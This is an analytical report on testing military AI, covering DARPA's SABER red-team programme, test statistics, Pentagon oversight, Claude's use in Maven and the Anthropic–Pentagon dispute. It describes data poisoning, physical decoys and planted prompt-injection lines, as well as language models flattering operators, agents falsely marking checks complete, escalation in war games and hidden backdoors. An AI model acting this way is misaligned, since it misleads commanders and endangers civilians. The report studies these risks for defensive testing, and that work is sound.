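The National Academies say that ordinary cyber threats, such as software flaws, insiders and network break-ins, often outweigh attacks on the AI itself, despite the attention those attacks receive. For example, an enemy who can log in to a drone's ground station has little need to fool the drone's camera.

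### Laboratory attacks and field risk

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate its output, according to DARPA's *SABER* programme page. In many later experiments, the attacker also has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and feeds altered images straight into the model. With the weights, the attacker can work out exactly which change to an image will do the most damage.

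On a battlefield, the enemy must either obtain the model's weights or design the attack without them. The deception must then work when captured by a real camera. According to DARPA, weather, lighting, movement of both the drone and the object, changes in distance and viewing angle, and the sensor's image processing can all interfere. DARPA concludes that laboratory work gives "a large upper bound" on how well attacks work, and that nobody knows how close they come to it in practice.

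An invented example shows how much less often an attack could succeed in the field than in the laboratory. Suppose a deceptive pattern fools a drone's model 90% of the time in the laboratory. In the field, the enemy has a 30% chance of obtaining a good enough copy of the model to design the pattern, the drone has a 50% chance of seeing the pattern from a suitable angle, and the pattern has a 60% chance of still working in the light and weather. If every step must succeed, and each probability already allows for the steps before it, the attack works about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6). Once the enemy has captured a working copy of the model, the 30% becomes 100% and the success rate rises to 27%, and it also rises for every other drone that carries the same model.

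The upper bound also applies only to the attack the researchers tried. An enemy might confuse the camera and jam a second sensor at the same time, which could do more harm than either attack alone. Bastian told bidders that nobody had yet combined physical deception, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare in the way a realistic test would need.

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on bringing civilian methods into military software, argues that validating a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave against an active adversary. The paper recommends software that automatically searches simulations for conditions in which a system fails, which is far cheaper than finding the failures in the field. It treats jamming, false signals and the blinding of sensors as the next steps for the method.

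### The SABER programme

DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 to measure these risks in the field. On the programme page, DARPA says that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown", and that nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings. DARPA was making the case for its own programme, so a reader might discount the claim a little, but the underlying complaint is specific. The Pentagon has well-established procedures for testing systems against hackers, and DARPA found nothing comparable for attacks on AI.

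The programme uses an AI red team, a group authorised to play the enemy and attack a system's AI parts to find weaknesses. Contractors develop the attack tools, and a government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Other developers, the "blue" teams, supply vehicles and drones they have already built for operational use. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said the least explored matter was how an adversary could combine different weaknesses to cause real harm.

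The attackers start without access to the system. DARPA's call for proposals rules out giving them passwords, planting backdoors in the sensors for them, or handing over model weights before an attack. However, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), they receive general information about the system and may get a stand-in to practise on. The exercises will also try different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. Comparing these levels could be one of the most useful parts of the programme, because it would show how much a stolen model would help an enemy.

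The first exercise uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain to a destination. It will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed. The second exercise uses rotary-wing drones, probably with only ordinary and thermal cameras, on missions such as reconnaissance or strike. The red team tries to reduce the share of missions that succeed. Bastian's slides describe these drones as using AI to complete missions after an enemy has cut off human control, so they closely resemble the invented drone.

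Each exercise consists of four one-week experiments over nine months. In the first month, the red team uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline. It tries newly developed ones in months three, six and nine. The blue system includes a working pipeline for retraining its model, so the red team can try to poison the training data as well as deceive the model in the field. DARPA said there were "no guarantees necessarily" that the blue team would train on the poisoned data, an uncertainty that a real enemy would also face.

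SABER covers models that classify or detect things and excludes generative AI. It counts only attacks that work through the AI. For example, it includes hacking into a vehicle and changing the model's weights to alter the vehicle's steering, but excludes hacking the steering directly. This isolates the extra risk that AI brings, but an army that wants to know how likely it is to lose the vehicle needs the total risk, including from direct attacks, which may be easier.

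The 24-month plan allows four months for preparation, nine for each of the two exercises and two to wrap up. DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates the defence company BAE Systems' contract to 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical-world attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May. If the plan started in February, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

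No SABER results were public by early December 2026. Their absence is not evidence that the attacks worked or failed, because the programme handles information classified as Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything.

DARPA told bidders that SABER was for assessing vulnerabilities, not for defence, although Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) presented the company's $3.9 million contract as defensive work. The blue teams will learn what the attackers found, but fixing it is outside the programme.

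### Scoring the attackers

DARPA measures progress with a score called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

*ARTE = 1 ÷ (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)*

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 8 km/h under attack, P is 0.4. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack. DARPA will scale both to between zero and one after seeing the baseline results. The three θ terms are weights that add up to one and express how much each factor matters. Attackers want P, T and C to be small, so a higher ARTE means a more effective red team.

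With equal weights, an attack with P = 0.4, T = 0.5 and C = 0.3 has an average of 0.4 and an ARTE of 2.5. If the red team prepares the same attack faster and cuts T to 0.2, the average falls to 0.3 and ARTE rises by a third, to 3.33. DARPA's targets are increases over the baseline of 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine, so the team would have passed the month-six target without slowing the vehicle any further.

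An enemy that can devise an attack in an hour can respond to a new model on the day it arrives, but if the attack takes a month, the army may already have replaced the model. Automation could cut that time sharply. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent that their company, Dreadnode, built to reduce red teams' preparation from weeks to hours. Bastian's long-term aim for SABER is also an automated tool that recommends which attacks to try. Such tools would improve ARTE by saving time, even if they found no new weaknesses.

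A single score can hide which factor has changed. With equal weights, an attack that does no harm (P = 1) but takes almost no time or money (T and C both 0.05) has an ARTE of 2.73, higher than the 2.5 of the original attack, which cut the vehicle's speed by 60%. DARPA can prevent this by giving performance more weight. If θP is 0.8 and the other weights are 0.1 each, the original attack still has an ARTE of 2.5, while the harmless one drops to 1.23. But DARPA may choose different weights for the two exercises, and it will scale time and cost separately for each. A score of 3 for the ground vehicle and 2 for the drone would therefore not show that the vehicle is easier to attack.

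Bastian's slides also describe the inverse of ARTE as "a proxy measure for operational security risk". Taken literally, this is backwards, because the inverse fell from 0.4 to 0.3 when the red team in the example became faster. The inverse makes more sense as a measure of the attacker's burden, since it is high when attacks are slow, expensive or ineffective.

The slides have a similar problem with the drone. They define P as performance under attack divided by normal performance, but list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. If drones normally succeed on 80% of missions and an attack cuts that to 40%, P is 0.5 (40 ÷ 80) under the definition in the call for proposals. Using the failure rate gives 0.75 (60 ÷ 80), and a more damaging attack would then raise P and lower the red team's score. DARPA presumably intends the definition in the call for proposals.

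The most serious omission is that the measure does not distinguish between kinds of failure. An attack that sends a strike drone home with its warhead unused and one that steers it into a bus both count as a failed mission, though a safety analyst might welcome the first outcome and would call the second catastrophic. DARPA says it designed ARTE to show trade-offs among possible attacks rather than to find a single best one. ARTE would serve that purpose better if published results listed P, T and C separately, along with the number of strikes on the wrong object.

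### Cyber red teams and AI red teams

Armed forces and companies used red teams to test computer networks for decades before anyone formed one for AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should develop as a branch of that older practice. Their main reason is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness is in the model or in the software around it. A team that tests only one of these may miss the route an enemy would take.

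Cyber red teams and AI red teams seem to work separately. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand or scanning the wider system for weaknesses. Military red teams seldom publish, so the divide may be narrower inside the armed forces.

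Cyber teams would bring some useful habits. They profile a particular enemy's aims and resources, and agree rules of engagement with the system's owner before they start. They also have established routines for telling other affected parties about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data from its models. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Drones from different manufacturers could likewise share a flaw, and military secrecy would make it harder to pass on a warning.

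Cyber teams would have to learn that many AI flaws have no patch. A programmer can often repair an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code. But researchers have spent more than a decade studying images that fool classifiers and, according to Sinha and colleagues, have made little progress in making models robust to them. Some conventional flaws also lack a general fix. For Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, the industry blocks known versions, makes attacks harder to carry out and adds other layers of protection.

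Some researchers want to keep AI security separate from cybersecurity because, they argue, AI differs so much from ordinary software that it needs its own centres for reporting flaws, and cybersecurity's procedures could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attacks often exploit the connection between the model and the software around it, and that neither an AI specialist nor a cybersecurity specialist would find such attacks alone. This reply is convincing for weapons, because an enemy may use hacking to get the copy of the model it needs to design a good decoy. SABER has adopted much of this combined approach by recruiting hackers, electronic-warfare specialists and AI researchers into one red team, though it leaves out attacks that bypass the AI.

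If engineers cannot patch a flaw that the red team reports, the army has to change how it uses the weapon. For example, the team might show that a painted pattern makes the drone label lorries as armoured vehicles. Engineers can retrain the model to ignore that pattern, but the enemy can look for another. A second sensor of a different type would make that search harder. The commander could also forbid the drone to attack without a link to its operator wherever the enemy has had time to prepare the ground.

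## What can testing prove before and after a weapon is fielded?

Before a commander lets the drone attack without its link, someone has to estimate how often it would attack the wrong vehicle. The evidence comes from three kinds of testing. Engineers run developmental tests while they are building the weapon. They try the recognition model on recorded images, fly prototypes over a range and fix what goes wrong. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, often against a mock enemy. Monitoring continues for as long as the weapon is in service.

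Developmental tests are the best way to locate a fault, because engineers can repeat a scene and change one thing at a time. But their scores can be misleading. Suppose the model mislabels one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as armoured. If the drone passes 50 civilian vehicles on each flight, and the errors are unrelated, about 5% of flights will include a false target. The think tank CNAS (2025) makes the general point that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance.

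Operational tests measure how the drone, the radio and a tired operator perform together, but flights are expensive, so there are few of them. Monitoring after fielding covers far more flights, against a real enemy, but there is often no way to check whether the model identified a target correctly. After the drone destroys a vehicle under trees, nobody may be able to establish what the vehicle was, and a tank that the model missed may leave no record.

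### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone makes *n* independent test flights and none ends in a wrong attack. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, and call it the 95% upper bound. When *n* is large, the answer is roughly:

*95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers can claim a bound of 1% after 300 flights without a failure, and 0.1% after 3,000. One failure in 300 flights raises the bound to about 1.6%. Testers would then need about 475 flights in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

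A weapon that completes 300 test flights without a wrong attack could still have a failure rate of almost 1%. Over the 5,000 flights an army might plan, that rate would mean nearly 50 wrong attacks.

The flights also have to be independent. If testers film 30 vehicles ten times each, they have 300 recordings, but the model may give the same answer every time it sees a given vehicle. In that case the evidence is closer to 30 trials, with a bound of 10%. The definition of failure also matters, because a model that never labelled anything as a tank would complete every flight without a wrong attack. Testers therefore measure both precision, the share of the model's "tank" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real tanks that it finds.

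### When the conditions change

The bound holds only for flights like those in the test. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and sensors stopped recognising them (*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Lieber Institute). If the drone was tested only on bare tanks, even 3,000 flights without a failure are no evidence of how it would perform against tanks covered in tyres.

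A new season has a similar effect. If only 30 of the 3,000 clean flights took place over snow, the bound for snow is about 10%, although the bound for the whole set is 0.1%. If none did, there is no bound for snow. Suppose testers have shown a failure rate below 1% in summer but have flown no tests over snow, and a fifth of the army's flights will be over snow. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%, because the tests don't rule out failure on every snow flight, however unlikely that is.

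Updating the model is a bigger problem, because the earlier failure-free flights tested only the old version. Training also involves chance, so training twice on the same data can produce two different models. If engineers issue a new model every month, repeating 300 flights for each version means flying ten a day, and repeating 3,000 means flying 100 a day.

### How testers stretch the evidence

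One response is to spread the flights across conditions. Four seasons, three levels of light, four types of terrain and five kinds of disguise make 240 combinations, and flying 300 times in each would take 72,000 flights. Testers can instead cover every *pair* of conditions at least once, which takes only about 20 combinations. That will expose a gross failure, such as a model that is useless over snow at dusk, but a few flights per combination can't show that the failure rate is low in any of them.

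Simulation is much cheaper and lets testers try situations that would be too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a school bus driving between two tanks. But if the drone completes a million simulated flights without a failure, the 3/*n* rule limits only its failure rate in the simulator. To find out whether the drone fails as rarely in real flights, testers have to recreate real flights in the simulator and compare the results, including the failures. They can do that only for conditions in which the drone has flown.

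Testers can also state the operating envelope and restrict the drone to it. For the drone, part of the envelope might look like this.

| Condition | Tested range | Check during flight |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Above freezing | Thermometer |
| Light | Full daylight | Clock and camera exposure |
| Height | 300 to 800 metres | Altimeter |
| Place | Two farming districts | Satellite navigation, unless the enemy jams it |
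| Disguise | Bare vehicles and netting | No direct check |

The last row is the most difficult. In 2023 the National Academies warned that AI models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. Conditions may also change too slowly for anyone to notice, as when dirt builds up on a sensor. Even an update to the sensor's software can change the images enough to affect the model's performance.

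Engineers can add a monitor, separate software that looks for unfamiliar images and sends the drone home when it finds them. If the monitor caught three quarters of the flights in untested conditions, the worst case in the snow example would fall from 21% to about 6%. But testers would have to measure that catch rate separately, and they can try only the surprises they have thought of. A more sensitive monitor would catch more of these flights but would also abandon more good missions.

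A staged release makes early service a further test. For the first month, the drone might attack only with an operator's approval, while its software records what it would have attacked alone. Forty drones flying three times a day would produce 3,000 such records in 25 days. Someone still has to check the labels. The records also come from places where the radio worked, whereas the drone would act alone in places with more jamming and perhaps more decoys.

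After an update, engineers can run the old and new models on the same recorded scenes and review only the scenes where they disagree. If the models disagree on 50 scenes out of 10,000, a person can inspect all 50 in an afternoon. This makes retesting much faster, but it misses any mistake that both versions make. Reusing the recordings also makes them a weaker test, because engineers who keep adjusting the model until it passes may only be fitting it to those recordings.

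### The Pentagon's rules and its test office

The National Academies' 2023 study found that the Air Force's existing tests could detect a general drop in performance, but not every cyber breach. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, made many of the remedies mandatory in operational testing. Testers must keep an independent set of data that developers never see, include unfamiliar examples in it and enlarge it over time. Programme managers must set criteria for retesting after a weapon enters service. The manual also calls for timely detection of data drift and for ways to return to an earlier version. Live-fire tests must include attacks such as poisoning and evasion, for which SABER is developing tools.

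The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its companion on autonomous systems (2025) cover developmental testing. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental testers, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urge the department to treat testing as a process that starts with the design rather than a single event.

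The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum requires both rapid deployment and rigorous testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that it doesn't make any specific office responsible for ensuring the systems are reliable or direct any money to that work.

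The armed services run their own operational tests, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office is independent of the services, oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures that included deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to the Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He called some of its functions redundant, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that he had concluded the office was slowing the delivery of weapons. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think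 tank* reported that the Pentagon also ended the office's contracted work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that supplied much of its technical analysis.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO attributes that drop to several factors. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

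GAO suggests considering whether the office needs an explicit requirement to oversee programmes outside the "major" category. A cheap drone that an army buys in a hurry could easily fall outside that category. Outsiders can also check less than before, because the office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

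### The lawyers' test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol. Michael Meier explains in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that the Pentagon denies that it has a general legal duty to review new weapons, but has done so as a matter of policy since 1974. Its lawyers ask whether the weapon's design would cause unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited type. They can also recommend limits on its use.

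A drone with an ordinary anti-tank warhead is unlikely to fail on the first or last question. Whether it is indiscriminate depends partly on how well the model separates tanks from lorries, so the lawyer needs the test results. The lawyer might approve the drone only for use within its operating envelope. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that the legal review, the Pentagon's separate policy review of autonomous weapons and the technical tests all draw on the same evidence. They add that producing this evidence can take longer than a company needs to build the next version of the model.

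US Army policy requires a new legal opinion if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. Retraining the drone to recognise tanks covered in tyres arguably changes neither, since its targets would still be tanks. But the new model might also label a lorry loaded with scrap tyres as a tank. A rule based on intended use and expected effects can miss unintended changes like this, which are the main danger in retraining. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining requires a new review.

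They also propose that lawyers in the field carry out first reviews, regional headquarters review changes to weapons already approved in their basic form, and a central board fast-track urgent cases. Meier would also move reviews closer to the front, with help from the specialists who do them now. A lawyer in the field will know local conditions better, but may struggle to interpret a retrained model's error rates and may be advising the commander who wants the weapon.

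In September 2026, Wood and Hamilton proposed placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. An adviser could spot a problem while a redesign is still cheap. But the companies would choose whether to take the advice, so the armed forces would still need someone else to make the final decision. None of these proposals would reduce the number of flights needed to support a claim of "below 1%".

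### Delay and its costs

In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The accompanying strategy listed testing among the "blockers" to fielding AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and set up a board that can waive rules not fixed by law. The argument for speed is serious, because soldiers die while they wait for a weapon that would have protected them, and the enemy may have changed its camouflage by the time a long test ends.

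Soldiers also die when a weapon fails, as happened with the M16. Skipping tests may not even save much time, because Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it.

A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how likely a hidden fault is. Suppose a three-month test delays a drone that would save two soldiers a month, so six soldiers die because of the delay. Suppose also that if the drone has a hidden fault, the test would find it, and that without the test the fault would kill 40 people before anyone traced it. Testing then saves lives on balance if the chance of such a fault is above 15%. People who want speed tend to assume that the chance is low, and people who want tests tend to assume that it is high, but neither side can know much about the chance for a new model until someone has done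 some testing.

Skipping the first tests is therefore the hardest to justify. Before any flights, the failure rate could be almost anything. After 300 flights without a failure, its upper bound is 1%, and another 2,700 without a failure lower that bound by only 0.9 percentage points. Whether the extra flights are worth the wait depends on how many drones the army will fly, and where. The army could also field the drone early with an operator approving each attack, and lock the setting that lets it attack without a link to the operator until testing has produced enough evidence. Until then, an enemy with a good jammer could stop many of the drones from attacking by cutting that link.

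## What changes when language models and AI agents join the chain?

Suppose the headquarters that launches the drone uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the intelligence reports, proposes the search rectangle and drafts the mission order, including what the drone will do if it loses its link. An officer signs the order. The drone's recognition model can only mislabel what passes in front of its camera, but the language model can make a mistake earlier, for example in a summary that wrongly convinces the commander that nobody lives in the search area.

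### What the models do

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several tools of this kind in the Pentagon's main targeting software. One lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded. Another provides assistants that can use an organisation's own data and software. A former technology chief of the programme said language models can also look for patterns across thousands of objects that vision models have detected, and suggest courses of action.

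Some of these assistants are AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses steps and uses other software to carry them out, without a person directing each one. In March 2026, Palantir, which makes Maven, published an example in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. Palantir's demonstration shows what the software can do, but not how often soldiers rely on it.

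AI appeals to militaries because it can save time. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase.

Whether software gives people more time to think about each target depends on how many targets their commanders want. Suppose a team has 200 working hours a day and handles 10 targets. If it spends 3% of that time on analysis, it has 6 hours, or 36 minutes per target. If software frees half the team's time, it has 100 hours for analysis, which is an hour each for 100 targets but only 12 minutes each for 500.

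### What is known about Claude in Maven

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). CSIS adds that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks and had supplied Maven's language models up to the time CSIS was writing, in 2026.

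Claude's role in the Iran war has been reported but not confirmed. OODA Loop summarises a news report, based on three unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude helped find and prioritise 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by criteria such as type of installation. But Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) argues that Claude mainly coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets, though it concedes that its account of the system is somewhat speculative. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

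These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model that turns an officer's question into a database search and arranges the results can affect which targets the officer sees, even if it never recommends one. It is unclear whether Claude was still running in Maven by December 2026.

### How an error reaches a strike

Language models can write fluent, specific sentences that are false. The headquarters assistant might write that "no civilians have been seen near the farm since Tuesday" when the reports don't mention civilians. The commander reads this and signs an order permitting attacks without the link. If a summary contains 20 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the summary has about an 18% chance of including at least one false statement.

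An analyst should sample the summaries and check whether each statement cites a passage that supports it. Checking citations cannot reveal omissions, so testers should also add an important report to the source material, such as one about a family returning to the farm, and count how often the summary leaves it out.

An enemy can also plant instructions in the documents a language model reads. The model receives these documents and its user's instructions as one stream of text, and it does not reliably keep them apart. A social-media post or a captured file could contain a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to describe the vehicles at the farm as a command post. The officer would see an ordinary summary, and when the drone's camera then found vehicles at the farm, this would look like confirmation.

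A red team can plant such lines and measure how often they change the output. Telling the model to ignore them helps only up to a point. It is safer to limit what the model can do, so that the part that reads outside text cannot alter a target list or a mission order. SABER will not measure this danger because it excludes generative AI, as does the Pentagon's manual for operational tests.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that a model may give operators the answer they seem to want, for instance by understating the expected harm to civilians when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. An officer who types "confirm that the risk to civilians is low" may get a confirmation, and the commander may see only the answer. Whoever approves the strike should therefore see the question as well. Testers should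 word the same question in ten ways, including some that assume the opposite answer. If the farm is the top target in six answers and missing from four, the ranking is too unstable to support a strike.

Small errors grow as each step builds on the last. Suppose an intercepted call suggests that tanks have "possibly" moved to the farm. One agent drops the "possibly" from its summary, another ranks the farm highly, and a third chooses a munition and estimates civilian harm as if the site were a barracks. The lawyer then receives a file whose parts all agree. If five steps are each right 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error is nearly 10%. Annett and Giordano warn that such a process can reinforce its own assumptions. For example, if someone saves the first summary to the database, the next search may return it as if it were a second source.

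Analysts should trace every claim to the original sensor or report, and count those original sources rather than the documents that repeat them. They can also insert a known error at the first step and record where, if anywhere, someone catches it. They should test older software the same way. According to Forecast International, the US strike on an Iranian girls' school apparently resulted from out-of-date intelligence rather than anything a language model wrote.

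The last problem is that a system may satisfy its instructions in a way nobody intended. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. A commander would then approve real but unimportant targets while the important ones stayed far down the list. Agents can do more damage because they act. If an agent is told to finish a civilian check by 2 p.m., it might search one old image, find nobody and mark the check complete, and the officer would see only that the check was done.

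Testers should give agents tasks that they cannot honestly complete, perhaps by disconnecting the image server, and see whether they report the failure. They should then use records kept by other software to check what the agent did. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to preserve their written reasoning for inspection. That helps only if the reasoning matches what produced the answer, so they suggest making this a condition of purchase.

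They also recommend that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. At 12 minutes per target, six stages leave two minutes for each review. Language models might also catch human mistakes, such as two reports that place the same convoy in different towns. The speed figures don't show which effect is larger, because they are counts of targets and staff rather than errors.

### Models in simulated crises

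Several researchers have tested how language models behave when the models make the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose an action, so it could bluff. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

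Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises as evidence that models tend to escalate under time pressure. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). No model chose to give ground, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline.

A figure like 95% is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, offers a comparison, though with older OpenAI models and a different scenario. They had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had the models simulate the same teams. The models made broadly similar choices, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the instructions and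 on which model the researchers used. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference, which is a good reason not to use such models in place of human players.

Neither experiment can show how often a fielded system would give bad advice. Maven's users ask for summaries and options, whereas Payne's models commanded countries and had no staff to overrule them. A model may also treat an obviously fictional crisis as a game, in which using a nuclear weapon has no real consequences. The sample was small, at 21 games among three models, and developers have since replaced those versions. The effect of the deadline is the most useful result for a targeting staff, because analysts could test for it by giving the fielded system the same case with and without time pressure and comparing the options it proposes.

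### The supplier as a risk

A military that uses a commercial model also depends on the company that trains it. In 2026 this dependence led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

Anthropic's terms for military users barred using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused.

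President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from military systems as a contractor or subcontractor. He also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

The Pentagon's case rested largely on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and objected that the company wanted a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use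 in an operation, which raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding and that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to the use.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see what users typed. This weakened the fear of a remote shutdown. The company could enforce its two restrictions only through the contract. Government lawyers shifted to arguing that Anthropic might deliver an update it had secretly corrupted.

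That risk is real in principle, because a corrupted version of Claude could contain a backdoor. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red teaming. The same is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque AI models, so the remaining question was whether the government trusted the company.

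The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a stronger version of the government's case. The institute argues that a supplier that can withhold, change or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A commander whose staff rely on Claude has reason to worry about losing it mid-campaign, whatever the company's motives.

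But a restriction can also be useful safety information. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. An army would be unwise to punish a maker for saying that its drone was untested over snow. This defence fits the limit on autonomous warfare better than the limit on surveillance, which also rested on a view about what the law should cover. In any case, the Pentagon could have bought another model, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

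### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The company won in California on 27 August 2026 but lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
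| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Is a hostile motive needed? | Yes; open disagreement over a contract is not enough | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The cause was the refused contract term, not the company's views |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

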